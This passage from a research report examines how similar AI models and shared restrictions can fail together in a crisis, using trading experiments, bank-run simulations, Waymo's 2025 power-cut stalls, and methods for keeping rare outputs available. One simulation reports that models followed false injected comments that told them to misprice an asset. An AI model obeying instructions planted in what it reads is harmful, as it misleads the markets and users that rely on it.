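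Shared mistakes are more relevant to a crisis than shared metaphors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. On a question with one right answer and three wrong ones, two models that choose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

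It is less clear that restrictions cause the similarity. Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that developers may share data or train on text from one another's models. In their tests of single models with top-p sampling, 79% of cases had an average similarity above 0.8. With min-p at a temperature of 2, about 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8, so looser sampling seems to remove only part of the repetition. To find the effect of post-training, researchers would have to check whether different developers' base models are less alike than the assistants built from them.

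### What financial authorities have warned about

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) summarises several versions of this concern raised by financial authorities. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said that AI traders might act alike because they rely on the same models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee pointed to market concentration as a possible cause in 2025. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that herding was among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI.

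Institutions that use similar AI models for trading and risk management may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. Ross and colleagues cite this concern from a December 2025 report by the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. Such warnings describe what could happen. Hansen and Lee consider it too early to see the effects of generative AI in market-wide data, so the evidence comes from experiments.

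"Herding" can mean imitating others or independently reaching the same decision. A trader who sees others selling may imitate them despite having private information that the price will rise. Traders who never see one another's decisions may also sell at the same moment because they have read the same news and reasoned about it in the same way. Hiding other people's trades would prevent only the imitation. The main experiments seem to contradict one another partly because they test different kinds of herding.

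### Whether language models follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee, US Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, tested imitation among language models. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four models as the traders: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see all earlier trades and receives a private signal, right 70% of the time, about the asset's value. Before each trade, every trader decides what to do if the signal is good and if it is bad. One trader, chosen at random, then trades, and the price changes. A trader who buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one is using private information. A trader who would buy on either signal after a run of purchases is herding.

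In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding is never profitable. The models used their private signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price responds more slowly, so following the other traders is sometimes the most profitable choice. The table shows the results for this second version.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Models told when herding pays |
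|---|---|---|---|
| Trader used the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Trader herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herding would have been most profitable | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

The other decisions included not trading. The models did not herd at any of three temperatures between 0 and 1, so this restriction did not change the main result.

The models avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 decided to sell because it reasoned that a bad signal gave the asset an average value of 30. It had left out the information in the earlier purchases, which raised the average value to 83 and made buying the better choice. A model that corrected this mistake would herd more often, so the independence of these older models is weak evidence that newer models that reason better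 will also act independently.

Hansen and Lee told some of the models to maximise profit as professional traders or automated advisers, but this did little to make them herd. Herding became common only when the prompt explained at which points it was the best choice. The models then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm would struggle to give such precise guidance in a real market, where nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right.

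Profitable herding usually made prices more accurate but occasionally made them almost completely wrong. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets, each with 100 rounds of trading, based on the guided models' behaviour. In three quarters of the markets, the final price was within 0.13 of the asset's true value. In the worst case, it was off by 99.99 out of a possible 100. Errors this large can happen when the first few traders act on misleading signals and the rest follow them.

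Another test came closer to Stillman's changed conditions. The original signals were white and blue, which have no obvious meaning in finance. When the signals were instead green for good news and red for bad, the models used them correctly in 98.5% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two colours and explained the new meaning, that share fell to 50.8%, and a quarter of all decisions were exactly backwards. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Traders who all relied on Claude 3.5 would have bought on bad news and sold on good news without copying one another.

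### When investors have to guess what others will do

In the working paper *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues removed the opportunity to imitate by having investors decide at the same moment whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Each investor therefore has to guess what the others will do. The European Central Bank published the paper without endorsing its views.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early and receive 1 each. The return for those who stay depends on the strength of the economy, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every withdrawal costs the remaining investors something. If W investors withdraw, each investor who stays receives

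2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody withdraws and about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying pays more than withdrawing as long as fewer than 20 others withdraw. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between these values, the best choice depends on how many others withdraw, as in a bank run.

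Anand and colleagues used 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model as investors, all with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, the least random setting. The copies all made the right choice when one action was clearly better, but disagreed when neither was. In their written reasoning, some expected the other investors to stay, some assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or withdraw, and some planned for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between calls to the model apparently led to these different conclusions. The result is evidence against assuming that systems with similar restrictions will make identical decisions.

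The outcome changed when each investor received a slightly inaccurate private measurement of θ instead of its exact value. In a test with θ at 0.55, all 30 copies reasoned that the others would withdraw if their measurements fell below some threshold. Yet 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, because their measurements differed. Similar reasoning leads to the same action only if the systems also receive similar information.

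Q-learning programs, which are much simpler and learn by trial and error without language, came closer to the disaster that Stillman describes. Each of the 30 programs estimated what it earned by staying and by withdrawing, and after every attempt it moved the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. In one version of the game, investors who stayed had a probability θ of earning 2, before the cost of withdrawals, and otherwise earned nothing.

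At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws, compared with 1 for withdrawing. But five defaults in a row reduce a program's estimate from 1.6 to about 0.94. The program then withdraws except when it experiments at random, and Anand and colleagues made these experiments rarer as training went on, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. Each withdrawal also lowers the return to staying for the other programs. For most values of θ, training ended with nearly all the programs withdrawing, even where staying was better whatever the others did.

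This is the clearest case in these experiments of many systems losing the same good action and doing harm together. The cause was a shared learning method that explored too little, which somewhat resembles narrowing in a language model. But the programs lost the action while conditions stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a restriction that works well in normal times fails when conditions change. The language models were largely unaffected by the risk of default because they calculated the average return instead of learning from individual losses.

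### Stronger models and shared information

Ross and colleagues tested whether different models independently make similar trades. They gave seven models 64 market descriptions that varied the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainder moved together between pairs of models.

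Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Ability and a shared developer together explained between 48% and 58% of the variation in similarity among the 21 pairs. A shared developer had no clear effect on its own, but only three pairs shared one, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

The similarity matters because it limits how much a large number of traders can balance one another out. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

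(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join, while the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The average of even a million such traders would therefore vary about as much as the average of two independent traders.

These numbers probably exaggerate the danger. The remainder may not be a mistake, since it includes responses to trends and analysts' opinions, and two good traders may respond to those similarly. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower the correlation between them even if their strategies were the same. The seven models are also a small sample. Crowding can happen even when the shared response is sensible, though, because many similar purchases raise the price whether or not they are wise.

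Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to see whether similar behaviour does harm. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 at about two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model, which received a noisy estimate of the true value. As language models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on which model was used. Acting alike helped because the models had roughly accurate information.

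In the next test, every trader read eight comments each round saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, traders who accepted the comments concluded that the asset was worth less than 100 and sold it when they should have bought. With only language models in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The table shows how often their trades moved the price towards the true value.

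| Model | Harmless comments | False comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

This shows that false information can make shared behaviour harmful instead of helpful. But restrictions on outputs did not cause the failure, because the same models were able to trade correctly when the comments were harmless. The false comments also included an instruction, so it is less surprising that the models obeyed. Each market contained copies of only one language model, so we can't tell from this test how much a mixture of models would have helped. Different models would probably have made the same mistake if they had all read and believed the same comments.

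Similar behaviour among automated traders was a problem before language models existed. Ross and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms with similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion in market value. In such events, speed adds to the danger of similarity because people have little time to notice that the programs are reacting to one another.

### One cautious rule in hundreds of cars

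A power cut in San Francisco showed how a shared restriction can affect systems outside a simulation. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city all follow the same rules. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for the answer.

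Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution soon after it began operating. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent a surge of requests that remote workers couldn't answer quickly enough. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, adding to the traffic jams.

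Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service. The cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases they eventually drove on by themselves. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure how many delays the rule caused.

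A rule that makes cars wait for remote help can work for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one has to wait about 15 minutes. The rule is reasonable for each car, because a short wait is better than a collision, but it fails when all the cars need help from the same people at once.

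Waiting cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that three or more of Waymo's cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. In its own filing, San Francisco also reported long waits for emergency dispatchers.

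The rule left the right action available. The cars could cross dark junctions and did so thousands of times, but in some cases they needed permission first, and it came too late. This fits the part of Stillman's argument about getting an output back in time. Because one company wrote the rule for every car, the case offers no evidence that independently developed systems would fail together. Waymo was also not the only cause of the city's gridlock, since the dark traffic lights affected human drivers too and police had to direct traffic by hand.

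Central control also made the rule easier to repair. Waymo resumed service the next day except where the power was still out. By the end of January, it had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to notify all its cars that an area had lost power so that they would send fewer requests. If a hundred companies had used the same rule in their products, each would have had to find and fix the problem separately.

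Those changes dealt with power cuts, but flooding caused the next disruptions. In November 2026, several Waymo taxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company temporarily paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, Waymo announced another pause across the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Stopping every car in advance also makes the whole fleet respond in the same way. It keeps the cars from blocking flooded streets, but it removes a transport option when the weather may make other travel harder.

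## Keeping rare outputs available in deployed systems

An organisation that runs a model in a product or service can widen the range of outputs by drawing more samples, asking for several answers at once, using a model trained to give distinct answers, or keeping another model in reserve. These methods all produce more candidates, so they only help if a verifier or a person can pick out the good one.

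### Drawing many samples and checking them

In repeated sampling, the system keeps drawing outputs and returns one that the verifier accepts. Suppose one output in 10,000 is good, and the verifier accepts every good output but also one bad output in 1,000. Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts about 11, and 10 of those are bad. Drawing more outputs doesn't change this proportion. A system that returns the first accepted output stops after about 900 draws on average, and about 10 times out of 11 it returns a bad one.

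Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a share p of outputs is good, and the verifier accepts a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, each draw produces an accepted output with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). A system that picks at random among the accepted outputs from N draws returns a good one with probability

(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Drawing more samples raises only the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one output. The first factor is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. The system's chance of returning a good output can't exceed this precision, however many samples are drawn. The table shows the precision of a verifier that accepts every good output.

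| Share of bad outputs accepted | Precision if 1 output in 100 is good | Precision if 1 output in 10,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 91% |

Programs that check formal mathematical proofs accept only correct proofs, but most other verifiers are much less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs were correct, about 1 in 4,000 of the outputs that verifier accepted would be correct. With a stricter verifier, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, about 1 in 330 accepted outputs would be correct.

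The formula also implies that answers that take many attempts to find are the least trustworthy. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts recheck mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted. Of the solutions that took the model two attempts, 28% failed the recheck. The share rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight.

If a wrong answer does harm, it may be better to stop early or return nothing. In the example with one good output in 10,000, returning an accepted output does more harm than good on average if the harm from a bad output is more than a tenth of the benefit from a good one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the verifier and a much larger set to find the errors it missed. Even when computation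 was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models, it could be zero when the harm from a wrong program exceeded the benefit from a correct one.

A verifier can also reject good outputs. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious because the system can keep sampling until a good output passes. More sampling doesn't help if the verifier rejects every correct solution, but they were unsure whether that happens in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports that in one batch of 222 verifiers written by models, between 68 and 75 rejected every test case, good or bad, depending on the experimental condition. A verifier that was accurate before a change can also reject every correct output afterward, like the tax verifier described earlier that still applied last year's law.

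Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one therefore made almost no difference on the mathematics problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, majority voting raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system drew 64 answers.

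Sampling widely also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per answer, the roughly 30,000 samples needed to find a 1-in-10,000 output would total about 15 million tokens. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when many requests share a budget, giving the hardest ones the most attempts wastes attempts on problems that are hopeless at that budget. A rule that used records of how a related model had done on the same problems raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such records, no rule did better than giving every unsolved problem an equal turn. Requests that arise from a sudden change tend to have no such records.

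Another way to save computation is to avoid drawing the same output twice. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) first have the model write an answer by always choosing the most probable token. Their program then goes back to the most probable alternative it has not yet tried, follows that branch to the end, and repeats. With eight answers per problem, a model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 52.4% of a set of programming problems this way, and 47.6% with random sampling under the same truncation rule.

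The advantage of searching for a rare output in order of probability, rather than sampling at random, depends on how many wordings are acceptable. At most 10,000 outputs can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, so a search in exact order of probability would find any one of them within 10,000 tries. But if the good answer's probability is spread over a million wordings, each wording is extremely rare, and random sampling may find one sooner. The method also searches only the tokens left after truncation. In the main experiments, one version ignored every token with a probability of 5% or less, which would exclude many unusual recommendations. A lower cutoff would keep more of them but add more branches to search.

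### Asking for several answers at once

Customers of closed models often can't change the sampling settings, but they can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, they ask the model for, say, five answers with a probability for each. They can also ask for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 10% each.

Zhang and colleagues found that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. On the poetry task, it preserved about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% when asking for one answer at a time. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased variety further, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality fell when a request asked for too many answers, especially with smaller models.

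In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution itself, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, was 0.52 when the model chose answers in separate calls and 0.03 when it described the distribution. A deployer can therefore have the model list the options and use an ordinary program to choose among them at random.

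A test on opinion surveys is more informative than asking a model to repeat percentages from its prompt, which is easy. When GPT-4o played 100 different respondents, its answers had an error of 0.46 compared with the real survey results. Asking it once for the distribution of answers reduced the error to 0.22. That is still a large error for fairly common opinions, so there is little reason to trust a stated probability of 1 in 10,000.

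Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come simply from asking for a list. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes from separate requests scored 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93 and jokes from verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, a plain list hardly helped, but verbalized sampling raised the score from 2.74 to 3.06. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several prompts in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* and got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in one request.

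Five candidates are few enough for a person to read, and the prompt is easy to try, so it is probably the first thing to use when a system's usual advice seems wrong. It won't help if the good answer is missing from the list or if nobody recognises it.

### Training for several distinct good answers

Mode-conditioned training teaches one model to answer in several ways, or modes, and the prompt determines which one it uses. In the geometry example from Slocum and colleagues, a trained model uses coordinates in only 1.7% of its attempts, so ten attempts have about a 16% chance of including that method at least once. If the system could request each method by name, it could give five attempts to each. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) divides attempts this way, using either specialist models or labels in the prompt, and reports efficiency gains of up to fourfold.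 The developer has to know the methods in advance or find them by grouping the training examples automatically.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method in which the modes emerge during training. The prompt gives the model only a label, from "role 1" to "role 6". Each role answers the same request and earns a reward for quality. It also earns a bonus for how much its answer differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if the answer's quality score reaches a minimum based on the original model's performance on that request. Further penalties discourage superficial differences, such as switching languages.

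When each was asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original 8-billion-parameter model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. After training, semantic diversity on open-ended requests not seen in training rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Leaving out the role restores ordinary single-answer behaviour, so a deployer can switch between narrow and varied output by changing one line of the prompt.

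The minimum quality score is essential, because a version trained for variety alone gave useless answers when it used its roles. Even with the minimum, quality fell somewhat. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on one creative test fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The trained model's roles also offered *The Night Tiger* and *The Night Fire*, which fit the request less well.

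For Stillman's problem, the main weakness is that a reward model sets the minimum score for the bonus during training. An answer that becomes good only after conditions change would have scored badly and earned no bonus. Per-problem anchoring is also limited because it protects rare answers only on problems where the old verifier would have accepted them. Both methods preserve alternatives that were already good, and a deployer can't add either during a crisis.

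### Keeping another model in reserve

A reserve model can be an earlier or less restricted version of the main one. A base model has more varied outputs but follows instructions poorly, so researchers have tried combining it with the post-trained model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a router chooses for each token between the base model, for variety, and the post-trained model, for quality. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a single hybrid made by restoring some of the base model's layers in the post-trained model. On open-ended questions, the hybrid was more varied than the other models in the comparison and still gave mostly correct answers. Verbalized sampling increased its variety further.

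Both approaches require access to the base model's weights, so they suit open models. A customer of a closed model depends on the provider to keep an older version running. A less restricted model may also answer dangerous requests that the main one refuses, so the deployer has to control access to it and test it separately.

A model from another developer may leave out different responses. Liu and colleagues had 18 models each produce 50 answers to every open-ended request, and scored each set of 50 for variety and quality together. The best single model reached 23.8% of the highest possible score. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have reached 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model from the request reached 26.3%, a little over a quarter of the possible gain. It learned from past requests, so it may choose less well when a request is unfamiliar.

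Models often fail on the same hard problems. Iyengar calculated that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would raise the share of mathematics problems solved by 5 points if the two failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. In another test, 26 of 500 software faults were not fixed by any of the 175 systems that had tried them. A deployer should therefore choose a reserve model based on which problems it solves when the main model fails, even if its average score is lower.

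### Recognising a change and switching

Running all these measures constantly would be expensive and would let in more bad outputs. In the example at the start of the report, the best system kept the rare action available but used it only after detecting a change in conditions.

Some changes are easy to detect. Governments publish new tax laws, and health authorities tell hospitals about new diseases. For other changes, a deployer can watch for unfamiliar terms in requests, more complaints, staff overruling the system more often, or new differences between models' outputs. Consensus sampling signals such differences when it abstains more often than usual.

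Ordinary performance figures may not show that a system is losing rare outputs. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) studied 36 public failures of automated systems and classed 53% as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sources included court documents and regulatory filings, so failures caught early are probably under-represented. Bajaj also cites a case, reported by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A deployer has to measure diversity directly to know whether alternatives are disappearing.

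False alarms are hard to avoid when changes are rare. If conditions change on 1% of days, and a monitor catches 90% of the changes but also sounds on 5% of normal days, only about 15% of its alarms are real. In the report's earlier example, switching to the rare action at every alarm would still be worthwhile, because a false alarm lost 10 points and a correct switch gained 150. If the rare action did serious harm in normal conditions, with a value of −1,000, switching at every alarm would lose about 49 points per decision on average. The alarm should then only alert a person to investigate.

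Delay has the same effect as missed alarms. A monitor that takes ten days to detect a month-long change misses a third of the decisions that needed the new response. If a market crash is over in half an hour, a committee that meets the next morning is too late for every decision made during the crash.

What to loosen depends on why the output is missing, and the least risky change should come first.

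| Reason the good output is missing | What to change | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention the change | Add the new facts | User or deployer |
| The verifier applies the old standard | Correct the verifier | Deployer |
| A rule or list is out of date | Correct the rule | Owner of the rule |
| Truncation removes it | Loosen the sampling settings | Whoever runs the model |
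| Training made it very rare | Ask for several answers, draw more samples or use the reserve model | Deployer |

Operators should correct the verifier before widening sampling, because otherwise the system will produce the new answer and then discard it. Relaxing safeguards generally would be a poor remedy for most of these causes. For example, a hospital whose list of diagnoses lacks a new disease needs to add that disease, and can leave every other restriction in place.

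A system can safely tighten its own limits or stop when an alarm sounds, unless stopping does harm, as it did with the driverless taxis in San Francisco. Loosening limits is riskier because an attacker can fake an emergency to trigger it. A deployer should therefore decide in advance who may approve each change, how long it lasts, and which restrictions nobody on duty can lift. For example, a chief pharmacist might be able to approve a new stock limit within minutes, while the ban on instructions for growing a dangerous virus stays in force regardless of any alarm.

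### Handing the decision to a person

A person can use information that never reaches the model, such as a phone call from another hospital, and can question whether the usual goal still makes sense. But people can also rule out good options, as some European governments did when they thought a national lockdown was impossible. In such cases, a model that lists several unusual options could help the person deciding.

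A human reviewer needs enough time and information to do more than approve whatever the system suggests. If a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and each review takes three minutes, reviewing 1% of them takes one reviewer half of each hour. If a sudden change sends half of the decisions for review, the deployer needs 25 reviewers. Waymo's remote workers faced this kind of surge when the traffic lights went out.

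Asking for one decision about the rule is often better than asking for hundreds of decisions about individual cases. A pharmacist who learns of an outbreak can raise the order limit for every branch, and the software can apply the new limit without further review. Waymo made a similar improvement when it found a way to alert all its cars to a power outage in an area. This doesn't work when cases differ in ways that matter, as with patients who may react differently to a treatment, or when there are only seconds to act. The deployer then has to choose a safe default in advance.

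### Tests before release

Single-attempt accuracy can rise while a model loses answers it used to reach, as Yue and colleagues found in the model they tracked. Developers should therefore report pass@k alongside single-attempt accuracy, with a k that matches how many samples the deployed system could draw. A result at 1,024 attempts is of little use for judging a chatbot that answers once.

Developers also need a question-by-question list of what each new version gained and lost, like the one Wu and colleagues compiled. Some questions will appear on the list only by chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts both before and after training, and the developer tries it 1,000 times with each version, the question has a 23% chance of looking lost and the same chance of looking gained. Retesting the apparently lost questions with fresh samples removes many of these errors. The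 developer can then look at what the remaining questions have in common. Losing a few unrelated questions may not matter, but losing every question that requires a particular method probably does.

A hospital could rehearse with the whole system by adding an invented announcement about a new disease to real requests, then recording whether a good response appears among the samples and whether the verifier accepts it. It could also time the alarm, the approval and the switch. The rehearsal should run at full scale because smaller tests can miss problems. Waymo's checks, for example, had worked in smaller power cuts. Staff should also use the reserve model in the rehearsal, because a model that nobody has run for a year may no longer work with the rest of the software.

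The verifier needs retesting whenever the model changes. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests wrongly accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, which makes fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to catch. A change in conditions also requires new tests. Iyengar's planning method used a small set of tasks with known answers to choose how many samples to draw, from which models, and how much to check them. In every setting, a version of it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. But its guarantee depends on future tasks resembling the ones in the set, so someone has to label new examples after a change.

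Rehearsals cover only changes that somebody has imagined, so they cannot include a true black swan. They can still reveal general weaknesses, such as a verifier that nobody knows how to update or an approval that takes three days.

### When wide sampling is worth the risk

Developers excluded most rare outputs because they were false, harmful or nonsensical, and wider sampling brings those back along with the good ones. Adding a verifier does not necessarily make the result safer than a single ordinary answer. Suppose one output in a million is dangerous and one in 10,000 is good. The verifier accepts every good output and 1% of the dangerous ones, and rejects everything else. About one in 10,000 accepted outputs is then dangerous, 100 times the rate among unfiltered outputs, because the verifier has also removed nearly all the harmless ones.

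Strict checking can also lower the success rate when the system has only one attempt. In Iyengar's data, a software-repair agent without a verifier fixed 32.5% of faults in a single attempt. With a verifier, only 25.1% of faults ended in an accepted fix, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

When a system's answers vary, two patients with the same symptoms might get different advice, and an auditor who repeats a request might not see the answer that caused a complaint. A deployer can reduce these problems by generating many candidates internally and then choosing one answer for everyone in the same situation, but if that choice is wrong, they all get the wrong answer.

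Wide sampling is most justified when outputs can be checked reliably with little effort and actions are easy to undo. Searching for a formal proof is close to ideal, because the checker rejects every false proof and a failed attempt uses only computation. Writing software in an isolated test environment is nearly as good if the tests are thorough. The six-legged robot could try unusual gaits from its repertoire for the same reasons. Brainstorming has no reliable check, but wide sampling does little harm there because a person can ignore bad ideas.

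Tight limits make more sense for a chatbot that gives drug doses directly to patients, or for software that sends irreversible payments, because nobody checks the output before it takes effect and one bad output can do lasting harm. A hospital can still sample widely if it shows the options to a doctor instead of the patient, since the doctor has the patient's records and can reject every option. Even this is too risky for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because just reading the output can cause the harm.
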